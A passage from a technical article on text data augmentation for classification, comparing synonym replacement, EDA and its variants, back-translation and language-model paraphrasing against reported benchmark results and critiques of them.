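|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 77.53 | 77.43 |
| WordNet synonyms | 77.50 | 77.40 |
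| Kobayashi's language model | 78.02 | 77.62 |
| Kobayashi's language model, with label | 78.20 | 77.83 |
| BERT | 79.00 | 78.60 |
| BERT, with label | 79.60 | 79.38 |

Wu and colleagues copied the first four rows from Kobayashi's paper, so part of BERT's lead may come from differences between the two sets of runs.

These gains are now of only historical interest, because none of the classifiers had any pretraining beyond, at most, ready-made word vectors. BERT had trained on a huge amount of text, and its suggestions probably carried some of that information into the classifier's training set, but a classifier fine-tuned from BERT already has that information.

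### How replacements go wrong

Many words have several senses, and a program that ignores context will mix them up. Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, give the example of "to back the government", where a thesaurus may offer "rear", a synonym of the noun "back". WordNet also lists "doer" and "worker" as synonyms for a second sense of "actor".

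Even a synonym that matches the intended sense of a word can break a collocation, a habitual combination of words. "Powerful" can often replace "strong", but "powerful tea" sounds unnatural. Such errors rarely change a sentiment or topic label, but they add to the bias that comes from unnatural text.

Embeddings have a worse problem with antonyms. A word's vector depends on the words that appear around it, so words with opposite meanings can end up close together. People write "the movie was fantastic" and "the movie was horrible" in much the same contexts, and Bayer and colleagues use this pair to show how replacing a word with a nearby one can reverse the label.

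Language models can also choose replacements that change a sentence's class, but the results are more fluent. If the program hides "good" in "this actor is good", the remaining words fit both praise and criticism, and BERT may well fill the gap with "bad" or "boring". The new sentence is natural, so a fluency check will not catch the error. These errors are systematic because they fall on the words that decide the class.

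### Repairs and their cost in variety

The easiest fix is to match the part of speech. Longpre and colleagues added this filter to EDA, so that a verb can only be replaced by another verb, which rules out "rear" for "back" in their example. The filter removes few good candidates, but it leaves many bad ones. It allows "doer" for "actor", since both are nouns, and it would allow "back roads" to become "backward road", since "back" and "backward" can both be adjectives.

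With a similarity threshold, a neighbour can replace a word only if the cosine similarity between the two is high enough. One study of Thai text in the survey by Bayer and colleagues set the threshold at 0.97. A strict threshold leaves many words with no replacement and still allows antonyms whose vectors are close enough. The results also depend heavily on the quality of the vectors. The survey lists a hate speech experiment that combined a threshold with a part-of-speech match and tried four sets of vectors. The change in F1 ranged from a gain of 1.0 points, with vectors trained on Wikipedia, to a loss of 22.7, with vectors trained on hate speech.

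Checking replacements by comparing whole texts can miss changes in meaning. Mayaleh and Mayaleh (2026), in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning*, measured an average similarity of 0.950 between film reviews and versions in which a language model had replaced words. In a review of several hundred words, replacing one "good" with "bad" would probably change the similarity very little.

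Counter-fitting adjusts word vectors to move known synonyms closer together and known antonyms further apart. The survey reports that augmentation with counter-fitted vectors gave mixed results and left considerably fewer words to choose from.

For language models, the main fix is to condition on the label, so that the model estimates the probability of a word given both its context and the sentence's label. Kobayashi's model replaced "fantastic" with "funny", "honest", "good" or "entertaining" when the label was positive, and with "tired", "forgettable", "bad" or "dull" when it was negative. Predictions for "actors" were similar under both labels, so the fix reduces variety little where the label does not matter. In the table above, conditioning on the label added about 0.2 points for Kobayashi's model and 0.6 to 0.8 for BERT.

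A label-conditioned language model has to learn what the labels mean from labelled examples, but people turn to augmentation when they have few of them. Bayer and colleagues note that the label-conditioned BERT may no longer preserve labels when data are scarce. They list later tests in which the model's effect on a recurrent network ranged from a gain of 6.5 points on one dataset to a loss of 5.8 on another.

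A program can also leave unchanged the words that determine the class. Xie and colleagues did this for topic classification by replacing only words with low TF-IDF scores. For sentiment, the protected words would include "fantastic" and "awful". This is safe, but it rules out the most instructive changes, such as replacing "awful" with "dreadful".

Another option is to generate sentences without restriction and filter them afterwards. In *Iterative Mask Filling* (2024), Kesgin and Amasyali train a classifier on the original texts, compute its loss on every new sentence and drop those with the highest loss. Keeping the 80% with the lowest loss gave the highest accuracy on three of their four datasets. The filter can remove correct examples as well as mislabelled ones, because the loss can also be high on a correct example that the classifier has yet to learn.

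Filters sharply reduce the number of possible versions of a sentence, because the choices for each word multiply. A sentence with five replaceable words and four candidates for each has 5⁵ = 3,125 versions, including the original. If the filters leave three replaceable words with one candidate each, there are 2³ = 8. Even without filters, all the versions have the same grammatical structure. *Not Enough Data?* (2019) argues that this is why methods that make only local changes presumably add little variety to a dataset as a whole.

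### Why a pretrained model gains so little

A pretrained classifier turns a text into a vector, then computes the label from that vector. If synonym replacement changes only "awful" to "dreadful" in a review, the new review has nearly the same vector, so training on it is almost like training on the original a second time.

Kesgin and Amasyali checked this with a small neural network on top of vectors from a pretrained model. They plotted the vectors of original and augmented sentences in two dimensions. The two groups overlapped completely for synonym replacement and for simple replacement by BERT, although such a plot can hide small differences. The table shows how one augmented copy per sentence affected accuracy, in per cent. The results for added real sentences indicate how much room for improvement there was.

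| Training data | New York Times topics | News categories | Financial sentiment | Twitter sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.46 | 58.98 | 67.23 | 62.25 |
| With synonym copies | 69.76 | 58.17 | 65.06 | 61.46 |
| With BERT replacements | 68.58 | 58.40 | 67.12 | 61.82 |
| With added real sentences | 74.70 | 63.35 | 68.59 | 65.16 |

On the two topic datasets, the changes from either kind of replacement are well within the variation between runs, but the two-point loss on financial sentiment is not. Bad synonyms may explain some of that loss, but random swaps and deletions caused losses of about the same size, so training on many near-copies may itself have done harm.

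If copies mostly repeat the originals, longer training should give the same benefit. Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, found this for methods that modify sentences. The methods helped when fine-tuning was hasty, but gave no benefit over a model that had been fine-tuned properly without them. This casts doubt on many small gains in the literature, since a comparison with an undertrained baseline favours any method that adds training steps.

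To see which examples need augmentation, Longpre and colleagues collected film reviews that a recurrent network classified correctly only with augmentation but RoBERTa classified correctly without it. A hundred of these reviews had 206 words that occurred nowhere else in the data, compared with an average of 116 for a hundred random reviews. Augmentation and pretraining both seem to help with unfamiliar words and phrasings. Longpre and colleagues expect new methods to help only if they supply patterns that matter for the task and were missing from pretraining. WordNet is unlikely to supply such patterns, because its entries are mostly ordinary English.

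The largest comparison makes it unlikely that synonym replacement fails because the synonyms are poor. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) more than 267,000 times on six datasets. They compared word replacement, word insertion and paraphrasing, each in an older version and in one where GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 did the rewriting. In a manual check, 95% to 97% of the texts with replaced or inserted words were valid, and most of the failures involved names. Yet replacement was the best of the three older techniques in only 18% of cases and the best of the three language model techniques in 14%, whereas three equally good techniques would each be best about a third of the time.

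Making 15 copies of each of 100 texts per label also cost more with a large language model (about $5) than with BERT (about 30 cents). Prices have fallen a lot since 2024, but that doesn't help if the synonyms don't improve the classifier.

Two recent studies are more favourable. Mayaleh and Mayaleh added one altered copy of each of 5,000 IMDb film reviews. They report that all the methods they tried improved performance and that replacement by a language model gave the most consistent gains for BERT. But their preprocessing removed stop words, and the standard English list in their toolkit includes "not", which can reverse the sentiment of a sentence. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) reports a much larger effect. WordNet synonyms raised a salary-prediction model's accuracy from about 80% to about 90%. The inputs were table rows written out as sentences, so their wording was probably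 far more uniform than that of ordinary text, and synonyms may have helped more for that reason. Reworded copies of test records in the training set would also raise the score, so a gain of ten points calls for a check that there were none.

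## Random edits and the EDA recipe

Synonym replacement is also one of the four operations in EDA, Wei and Zou's recipe. The other three insert, swap and delete words at random, without checking grammar or meaning. EDA needs no trained model and no data beyond WordNet, which probably explains much of its popularity as a baseline.

### The algorithm

The user sets α, which is roughly the share of words to change, and n_aug, the number of altered copies per sentence. For a sentence of l words, the program computes n = αl. It then makes each copy with one of these operations, chosen at random:

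1. Synonym replacement: pick n words that are not stop words and replace each with a random synonym.
2. Random insertion: pick a word that is not a stop word, find a random synonym of it, and put the synonym in a random position. Do this n times.
3. Random swap: pick two words and exchange their positions. Do this n times.
4. Random deletion: remove each word with probability p = α.

Every copy keeps the original label. Wei and Zou increase n, the number of edits, with sentence length because a long sentence can take more edits before the label no longer fits.

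For a 20-word sentence with α = 0.1, n is 2, so synonym replacement changes two words, insertion adds two, and two swaps move up to four. Deletion removes two words on average, but the number varies. It has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of removing at least one word, and in the other 12% of cases the copy is identical to the original. If the sentence contains a "not", deletion has a 10% chance of removing it. About one copy in four uses deletion, so the risk per copy is about 2.5%. With 16 copies, the chance that at least one has lost its "not" but kept its label is about a third.

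Wei and Zou's released program makes nine copies by default and accepts a separate α for each operation. It makes at least one edit per copy, however short the sentence. For a nine-word question, α = 0.05 and α = 0.1 both come to less than one word, so the first three operations make a single edit with either value.

### The original results and two reruns

Wei and Zou tested EDA on five sets of short texts. SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and CR (customer reviews) have sentiment labels. The others are SUBJ (subjective or objective sentences), TREC (questions sorted by answer type) and PC (pros and cons). They trained a CNN and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

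In *AEDA*, Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) repeated the experiment with the same code and the same five datasets. They had to split the data into training and test sets themselves because the original split was not public. They also tested their own variant, AEDA, which inserts only punctuation. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over both networks and all five datasets.

| Training examples | Wei and Zou: without → with EDA | Karimi and colleagues: without → with EDA | Karimi and colleagues: with AEDA |
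|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.9 → 79.9 | 75.0 → 76.8 | 78.2 |
| 2,000 | 84.6 → 85.4 | 83.2 → 81.8 | 84.2 |
| 5,000 | 86.9 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 84.9 | 86.9 |
| Full set | 87.8 → 88.6 | 87.9 → 86.3 | 88.4 |

In the rerun, EDA helped with 500 examples and hurt with 2,000 or more. The settings may account for part of the harm, since Karimi and colleagues added 16 copies per sentence at every dataset size, while Wei and Zou recommend four for large datasets. But extra copies on large datasets neither helped nor hurt in the original experiments, so the settings probably don't explain all of it. Karimi and colleagues suspect the cause is the different division of the data.

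*SoftEDA* (Choi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a second rerun, this time on full training sets. On the five original datasets, EDA raised the accuracy of the CNN and LSTM by an average of about 0.26 points, a third of the original gain. Individual changes ranged from −3.24 to +1.70 points. EDA also lowered accuracy on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. This is expected, because scrambling a grammatical sentence changes its correct label. The gain with a few hundred examples therefore has some independent support, but the gain on full datasets is doubtful.

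The best-known claim about EDA is that it can replace half the training data. Wei and Zou report an average accuracy of 88.6% with EDA on half the data, against 88.3% without it on all the data. More data hardly helped at that point, which makes the result less impressive. Without augmentation, average accuracy rose by only 0.9 points between 5,000 examples and the full sets. They do not report how much results varied between seeds, so a difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

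### How much to edit

Wei and Zou also tried each operation alone, with α between 0.05 and 0.5. All four raised accuracy at low values. Synonym replacement hurt accuracy at high values, probably because too many substitutions change what the sentence is about. Swapping worked well up to α = 0.2 but declined from 0.3, where it comes close to shuffling the whole sentence. Deletion had the highest gains at low α but severely hurt accuracy at high α. Insertion was the least sensitive to α, possibly because it keeps all the original words in order. A value of 0.1 worked well for every operation.

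The best number of copies depends on the size of the dataset. With small training sets, many copies brought large gains, but with larger ones anything beyond four copies was no help. These are the recommended settings, with the size of the resulting training set:

| Original examples | α | Copies per sentence | Examples after augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 16 | 8,500 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 8 | 18,000 |
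| 5,000 | 0.1 | 4 | 25,000 |
| More | 0.1 | 4 | Five times the original |

### Why scrambled sentences can help

Surprisingly, training on scrambled text such as "roads back the of life" can improve a classifier. Wei and Zou offer two reasons. Synonym replacement and insertion add new words that may appear in the test set, and all four operations add noise, which makes overfitting harder. The first reason cannot explain the gains from swaps, deletions or inserted punctuation, because none of these adds new words.

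Noise works as regularisation, which means it stops a model from fitting the quirks of its training examples too closely. If "dreadful" is sometimes missing from a negative review, the model has to find other evidence of the sentiment. Another explanation is that the model learns an invariance, for instance that word order doesn't affect the label.

Many classification tasks come close to that invariance. In *Baseline Needs More Love*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM on sentences with their words shuffled and tested it on normal sentences. On a topic dataset, accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 72.8% after normal training. On Yelp sentiment, it fell from 95.1% to 93.5%. Even on SNLI, where changing the word order can change the correct label, the loss was only 0.3 points. They also tested models that pool the vectors of all the words, so their output does not depend on word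 order. On two of the datasets used for EDA, the best of these models came close to a CNN, with 93.0% against 93.4% on SUBJ and 92.2% against 93.6% on TREC. The gap was wider on SST-2, at 84.3% against 88.1%.

This explains why random swaps do so little harm, but it also means that models can learn little from them, because trained classifiers are often already insensitive to word order. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT and two similar models on SST-2, then reordered words in the sentences that the models had classified correctly. After a complete shuffle, 84% of the predictions were still correct, and after a swap of two nouns, 98% were. *ShufText* (2021) reports that shuffling also has very little effect on CNNs and LSTMs. An LSTM trained on only 500 examples may still be sensitive to word order, so it might learn something from swaps. With that many examples,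 EDA raised the LSTM's accuracy by 3.8 points and the CNN's by only 2.1, which would fit this explanation, since a CNN of this type already ignores where in the sentence a phrase stands.

Teaching models to ignore word order is generally dubious, however. When Pham and colleagues trained models to be more sensitive to word order, performance improved on question answering and most of the other tasks they tried, but not on SST-2.

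A simpler explanation, which also applies to synonym replacement, is that augmented models train for longer. Wei and Zou stopped training after three epochs (passes through the training set) without improvement. With 16 augmented copies per sentence, an epoch contains 17 times as many examples, so the augmented model gets far more updates before the same rule stops training. Piedboeuf and Langlais tested this explanation on BERT with a control that copies each training text unchanged. With 500 examples and careful fine-tuning, the average score was 75.8 without augmentation, 75.4 with exact copies and 75.2 with EDA. In another set-up, they moved the validation examples into the training set and trained for only four to eight epochs. EDA then raised the average from 75.8 to 77.8, but exact copies raised it to 78.6.

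For BERT, then, neither noise nor invariance seems necessary to explain the gains. This fits Wei and Zou's warning about pretrained models, which cited a study where EDA made a negligible difference to ULMFiT, an early pretrained model. The question is still open for networks trained from scratch, because neither Wei and Zou nor Karimi and colleagues tested exact copies as a control. Regularisation by noise probably explains part of the gains in these networks, but nobody can say how much without that control.

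### Do the labels survive?

Wei and Zou checked whether EDA preserves labels by comparing how a trained network represents original and edited sentences. They trained an LSTM on PC without augmentation, then gave it the test sentences and nine EDA copies of each. They plotted the vectors from one of the network's last layers in two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. The copies lay close to their originals, so Wei and Zou concluded that most had kept their labels.

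The plot supports only the weaker conclusion that this network treats the copies much like the originals. The label is still correct only if it fits what the edited sentence means to a reader. *Data Augmentation Using Pre-trained Transformer Models* (Kumar, Choudhary and Cho, 2020) gives the example of "a small impact with a big movie", which becomes praise if "impact" and "movie" change places. A network that ignores word order assigns both versions the same vector, so the plot would show a perfect match even though the copy's label is wrong. A network that had learned to ignore "not" would hide deleted negations in the same way, so the check is least reliable for the errors that a weak classifier is likely to make.

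It also covers only one dataset, whose texts average seven words, and gives no error rate.

Kumar and colleagues estimated label preservation by training a BERT classifier on all their labelled data and using it to label the edited sentences. Its label matched the original for 95.0% of EDA's copies on SST-2, 97.1% on SNIPS (commands to a voice assistant) and 87.2% on TREC. The lower figure for TREC makes sense, since the type of a short question can depend on one word such as "who" or "where". These figures are rough, because the classifier was only 91.9% accurate on held-out SST-2 sentences. Its training data also included the test sets, so some matches may come from its having trained on the original sentences.

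Human judgement is a better test. *Can vectors read minds better than experts?* (2021), a study of the automatic scoring of children's answers in a psychological test, argues against Wei and Zou's method because a tiny change in a text's vector can accompany a large change in its meaning. In the study, experts rescored 165 altered answers per augmentation method, and the researchers counted how often the score stayed the same.

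Wei and Zou accept that some copies will have wrong labels and cite a finding that deep learning tolerates a lot of label noise. This is weak evidence that deleted negations are harmless, because the errors they cause are not random.

### Punctuation, softer labels and selective edits

AEDA avoids most of these errors by leaving every word in place. For each copy, the program picks a random number between one and a third of the sentence's length in words, then inserts that many punctuation marks at random positions. It chooses each mark from the full stop, comma, semicolon, colon, question mark and exclamation mark. A 20-word sentence gets between one and six marks. One example ends "on the back roads; of life;."

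In Karimi and colleagues' experiments, AEDA beat EDA at every training set size. The advantage mostly disappeared in the rerun by Choi and colleagues, where AEDA raised CNN and LSTM accuracy on the five original datasets by an average of about 0.32 points, compared with 0.26 for EDA. When Piedboeuf and Langlais tried AEDA on BERT, it did not consistently beat exact copies.

SoftEDA, proposed by Choi and colleagues, keeps EDA's edits but makes the labels of the edited copies less certain. If s is the amount of smoothing and K is the number of classes, the original class gets a target probability of 1 − s + s/K, and every other class gets s/K. With two classes and s = 0.2, an edited positive review counts as 90% positive and 10% negative. This is a sensible response to doubtful labels, although it applies the same smoothing whether or not the edits damaged the text. The reported gains are hard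 to judge because they use the best of five values of s for each model and dataset. For the LSTM on SST-2, accuracy ranged from 74.2% to 78.4% depending on s, while training without augmentation gave 75.8%.

A more targeted solution is to choose which words to edit. Guo, Han and Huang (2022), in *Selective Text Augmentation with Word Roles for Low-Resource Text Classification*, score each word in two ways. The first score measures how typical word w is of class y in the training data:

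p(w | y) log [p(w | y) / p(w | ȳ)],

where ȳ stands for all the other classes. The score is zero for a word that is equally common everywhere. The second is the cosine similarity between the word's vector and that of the class name. Together the two scores sort words into four groups, shown here with examples for the class "electronics".

| | Similar in meaning to the class name | Not similar |
|---|---|---|
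| Typical of the class in the training data | Gold: "transistor", "circuit" | Venture: "signature", "Caruth" |
| Not typical | Bonus: "Computer", "systems" | Trivial: "had", "were" |

Venture words are the dangerous ones because their correlation with a class is spurious, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A classifier may learn that "signature" indicates electronics because the word happened to occur in those documents.

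The method can replace or delete any word except gold words, and it never inserts synonyms of venture words. Instead of swapping words, it makes some copies containing only the gold words plus a few trivial words and punctuation marks. With 50 training examples, average accuracy over five datasets was 52.0% without augmentation, 58.4% with EDA and 64.8% with selective editing. With 100 examples, the figures were 63.7%, 67.9% and 70.6%.

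Most of this benefit may come from cutting distracting words. In *What Have Been Learned & What Should Be Learned?*, the same three researchers tested an earlier version with a CNN on four news datasets. With 500 examples, a single copy of each text, reduced to its class-indicating words, raised average accuracy from 39.7% to 51.4%, while six EDA copies per text raised it to 51.8%. Replacing only class-indicating words did worse than replacing words at random (40.1% against 42.8%). The later version protects those words instead.

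Keywords summarize a news topic well but an opinion poorly. Like the TF-IDF filter of Xie and colleagues, selective deletion gives "not" little protection, because the word would probably count as trivial and could then be removed.

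## Back-translation and paraphrases written by language models

Unlike EDA's edits, a paraphrase can restructure a whole sentence and still read naturally. Back-translation was for years the usual way to produce paraphrases automatically, but large language models can now generate them from a prompt.

### Two meanings of the word

The term "back-translation" comes from research on machine translation, where it has a different meaning. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) wanted to improve an English-to-German system for which they had 4.2 million training sentence pairs and 160 million German sentences with no English counterpart. They used a German-to-English system to translate 3.6 million of these German sentences, then added the resulting pairs of machine-written English and human-written German to the training data.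 The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 2.8 to 3.4 points on news articles.

Back-translation as Sennrich and colleagues used it involves a single translation and does not produce a paraphrase. In both this method and round-trip translation, a machine writes the model's input and a person supplies the correct output. Sennrich and colleagues also added human writing that the model had never trained on, whereas round-trip translation only rewords the existing training data.

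One Turkish-to-English experiment suggests how much new English text matters. Machine-translating the English half of the existing sentence pairs gave each English sentence a second Turkish version but added no new English, and BLEU rose by 1.7 points on average. With new English text, it rose by 2.7 points, even though that text came from a different domain than the test sets.

From here on, back-translation means the round trip.

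### The round trip, step by step

Yu, Dohan and colleagues (2018), in *QANet*, used back-translation to enlarge SQuAD, which also meant finding each answer again in the reworded passage. They reworded a passage as follows:

1. Split the passage into sentences.
2. Translate each sentence into the pivot language, here French, and keep the k best translations.
3. Translate each of these back into English and again keep the k best, which gives k² candidates per sentence.
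4. Pick one candidate for each sentence at random and join the sentences up again.

With k = 5, every sentence has 25 candidates, so a passage of five sentences has 25⁵, or nearly ten million, possible versions.

Most of these versions are nearly the same, because the best translations of a sentence tend to differ by only a word or two, and translating them back often removes even that difference. When Cegin and colleagues generated up to 15 back-translations of each text, around 80% of the output was duplicates, which would leave about three different versions out of 15. Of the texts they checked, 98% to 99% were valid.

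Splitting a passage into sentences also removes context. In a review of a phone, "It was broken" becomes "Il était cassé" in French, which can be translated back as "He was broken".

### Beam search or sampling

The number of different paraphrases that back-translation produces depends mainly on decoding, the procedure that turns a translation system's probabilities into text. The system generates one word at a time and gives every possible next word a probability. Greedy search always takes the most probable word. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial translations at each step, so it usually finds a more probable sentence than greedy search does. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability.

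A temperature T makes sampling more or less cautious. It changes the probability pᵢ of word i to

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

Suppose the next word has three candidates with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of T = 1. These become about 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07 at T = 0.8, and about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. If all 20 words in a sentence were chosen this way, the chance of at least one third-choice word would be 88% at T = 1, about 75% at T = 0.8 and about 31% at T = 0.5. Small changes in temperature have a large effect because a single odd word can spoil a sentence.

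Another way to avoid odd words is to exclude the least probable ones. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable words. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9, so the set is small when a few words hold most of the probability and large when it is spread over many. *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, a 2022 paper, used nucleus sampling to try to produce text more varied than beam search gives and more faithful than pure sampling gives.

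*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) compares decoding methods in the most detail. It uses back-translation for its original purpose, training a translation system, in this case from English to German. The table gives the system's average BLEU score after training with 24 million extra sentence pairs, and the perplexity of the machine-written English. Perplexity is higher when text is harder for a language model to predict.

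| Source of the extra English text | BLEU of the trained system | Perplexity of the English |
|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity is for human text) | 31.00 | 75 |
| Beam search | 31.78 | 72 |
| Sampling from the ten most probable words | 32.94 | 87 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 33.51 | 500 |
| Beam search with added noise | 33.43 | 2,824 |

Beam search produced text that was slightly more predictable than human writing, and it helped least. Sampled text and text with added noise were the least natural, and they helped most. The noise consisted of deleting a tenth of the words, replacing another tenth with a filler and shuffling neighbouring words, which is close to what EDA does. According to the paper, beam search helps less because it always picks the standard phrasing, so a model soon fits the data and learns little more from it. The exception was settings with little parallel text, where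 sampling was not better.

Sampling can also add content that isn't in the source. One German sentence in the paper says that competing ideas of fairness underlie more than just the political debate. The sampled translation opens with "Mr President", which probably comes from parliamentary speeches in the training data. *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives an example in which unrestricted sampling added a whole unrelated sentence. It partly attributes this to label smoothing, a training technique that gives every word in the vocabulary a little probability, even words that make no sense in context. Turning off label smoothing, or restricting which words could be sampled, made the translation in that example accurate while keeping some variety.

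Beam search makes errors too, but they are harder to spot. Its version of the fairness sentence says the ideas "are not solely based on the political debate", whereas in the original the ideas underlie the debate. Neither mistake would affect a topic classifier, but this reversal could change the correct label in natural language inference.

For classification, Xie and colleagues also got their best results with moderate temperatures, from 0.7 to 0.9, although consistency training tolerates errors unusually well.

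### Choosing a pivot and a candidate

A second pivot language can add variety that the first one can't. Yu and colleagues trained their English-French systems on 36 million sentence pairs and their English-German systems on 4.5 million. Adding as many French back-translations as there were original examples raised F1 on SQuAD's development set from 82.7 to 83.2. Adding more French ones brought no further gain, but adding the same number of German ones instead raised F1 to 83.4, although the German systems were weaker.

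Yu and colleagues also varied how often training used each kind of text. F1 was highest, at 83.8, when the model trained on three original examples for every French back-translation and every German one. It fell to 83.1 when the French back-translations outnumbered the originals two to one. The researchers suspect that back-translations are too noisy to dominate the training data. These differences are small, and the paper does not report variation between runs.

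A pivot language related to English, such as German or French, should preserve more of the original structure than Japanese or Turkish would. Distant pivots may add more variety, but they also make translation errors more likely. In practice, the choice often depends on which languages have good translation systems.

The last step is to pick a candidate. Yu and colleagues chose at random, but Longpre and colleagues chose the candidate furthest from the original. They made one German translation of each sentence and six English translations of that, then took the one with the largest word edit distance. This is the smallest number of words one has to insert, delete or substitute to turn one sentence into the other. Here are three invented candidates for "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude":

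| Candidate | Word edit distance |
|---|---|
| The soup was cold and the waiter was impolite. | 1 |
| The soup was not cold and the waiter was rude. | 1 |
| The waiter was rude and the soup was cold. | 4 |

The harmless synonym and the added "not" get the same score, and the highest-scoring candidate contains no new words. Edit distance measures how much the wording changed, but not whether the meaning stayed the same. The most distant candidate is probably the most useful paraphrase if the translation system is reliable, but probably the worst mistranslation if the system is poor. Longpre and colleagues therefore warn that their rule needs adjusting to the translation system.

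### Variety against fidelity

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Transplant Then Regenerate* how back-translation can make a label wrong. It changed the end of one film review from "what a thrill ride" to "alarming ride", but the copy kept its positive label. A language model asked for a paraphrase wrote "exhilarating experience", which is blander than the original but still praise.

Other typical errors involve these kinds of text:

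- **Names.** In a passage that Yu and colleagues back-translated, the "Department of Pre-Professional Studies" became the "Department of Preparatory Studies".
- **Figurative language.** Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *SynSym*, worked with tweets about depression such as "My mind is quite literally killing me". They suspect that translation distorts such phrases.
- **Specialist terms.** These probably explain why back-translation failed on the clinical trial texts of Lowell and colleagues.
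- **Long sentences.** Yu and colleagues found that their systems tended to cut off paraphrases that were much longer than the sentences they had trained on. The lost part may contain the words that determine the label.

Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, measured variety and fidelity for several systems, using short Reddit comments. For variety they used Jaccard dissimilarity. If A and B are the sets of words in the original and the new text, it is

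1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is 0 if the two texts use the same words and 1 if they share none. For fidelity they used the cosine similarity between the two texts' vectors from a pretrained model.

| Method | Jaccard dissimilarity | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation by DeepL, a commercial translation service | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Back-translation by GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Back-translation by GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
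| Paraphrase by GPT-4, one at a time | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Back-translation by MarianMT, a family of small open models | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Back-translation by GPT-4-turbo | 0.96 | 0.15 |

As expected, similarity falls across the first four methods as the wording changes more. MarianMT changed about as many words as the GPT-4 paraphrases but preserved much less of the meaning, so a better system can stay closer to the original meaning without varying the wording less. The GPT-4-turbo figures look wrong. Its texts averaged 21 words, compared with 13 for the originals, and had almost nothing in common with them. Either the model did something other than translate, or the comparison paired texts with the wrong originals.

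### Asking a language model for paraphrases

Prompting a large language model is simpler to set up than back-translation. A program prompts the model to reword each training text, for instance to rewrite a review while keeping its opinion and all names, and stores the output under the original label. *AugGPT* by Dai and colleagues, the best-known method of this kind, uses ChatGPT to rephrase each training sentence several times.

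The program can request one paraphrase at a time or several at once. Separate requests may return the same sentence repeatedly, because the model has no record of its earlier answers. In a single request, the model can avoid repeating itself, and the program needs to send the instruction and the original text only once.

Radliński and colleagues tried generating paraphrases one at a time and several at once, but their results don't show which is better. Generating them one at a time led to better classifiers with GPT-4, while the best result with GPT-3.5 came from generating several at once and using all the paraphrases the model produced. Their variety scores don't show which method gives more varied paraphrases, because they compare each paraphrase with the original and would not reveal five identical ones.

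Language models make fewer outright errors than translation systems. Cegin and colleagues found that all the language model paraphrases they checked were valid. But models tend to tone things down. Kang and colleagues found that models often avoid explicit words for sensitive symptoms and use vaguer ones, such as "I wish to disappear". If paraphrases of angry complaints come out polite, the labels stay correct, but the training set no longer resembles what customers write.

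Filtering can remove some bad texts. Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o score how well each generated text expressed the intended symptoms, on a scale from 1 to 5, and dropped texts that scored 2 or lower. Without this step, F1 fell by 0.004 to 0.010 on their three datasets, which is close to the variation between runs. GPT-4o had also written the texts, so it probably missed some of its own errors when scoring them.

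Generating new examples differs from paraphrasing, although many papers treat the two together. A paraphrase starts from a labelled text and keeps its label, whereas a new example is made by giving a language model a label and asking for a text that matches it. The new texts can describe situations that don't appear in the training set, but no person has judged whether each text fits its label. When Radliński and colleagues asked a GPT model for sentences expressing embarrassment, it produced "I can't believe I just did that!", which could just as well express pride.

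Some methods fall in between. Wang and colleagues' method has a language model write text to go before and after the original, removes the original, and has the model fill the gap. In one example, a question about our galaxy's diameter became one about the number of stars in the Milky Way. The question is new, but the answer is still a number.

### Emotion classification: back-translation against exact copies

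Radliński and colleagues compared the three approaches on GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels. They augmented only the five rarest emotions, which had between 75 examples (grief) and 291 (embarrassment). They made back-translations through ten pivot languages with each of five systems. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write paraphrases and new examples. As a control, they added exact copies of the originals. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, LaBSE and DistilBERT. The table gives the average F1 for the five emotions. If they tried several versions of a method, the entry is the mean across those versions.

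| Added to the training set | LaBSE | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.211 | 0.174 |
| Exact copies, fivefold | 0.327 | 0.307 |
| Paraphrases (six versions) | 0.299 | 0.259 |
| New examples (four versions) | 0.301 | 0.283 |
| Back-translations (five systems) | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| Back-translations by DeepL only | 0.377 | 0.387 |

Radliński and colleagues conclude that back-translation gave the best results overall. However, exact copies, which add no new wording, produced roughly two thirds of DeepL's gain and beat the average paraphrase with both models. The main problem was probably that the rare emotions had too little weight in training, which any method of adding examples corrects.

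The suspicious GPT-4-turbo texts support this explanation. Training on them gave F1 scores of 0.309 and 0.313, about the same as training on exact copies of the originals. If the similarity measurements are right, texts almost unrelated to the originals worked as well as copies of them.

DeepL's lead over the copies could reflect useful variety, a larger number of added texts, or both, since ten pivots yield up to ten new texts per original, compared with five copies. The paper gives one score per setting with no measure of spread, and with classes this rare, another training run could easily change the ranking.

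### AugGPT with ten examples per class

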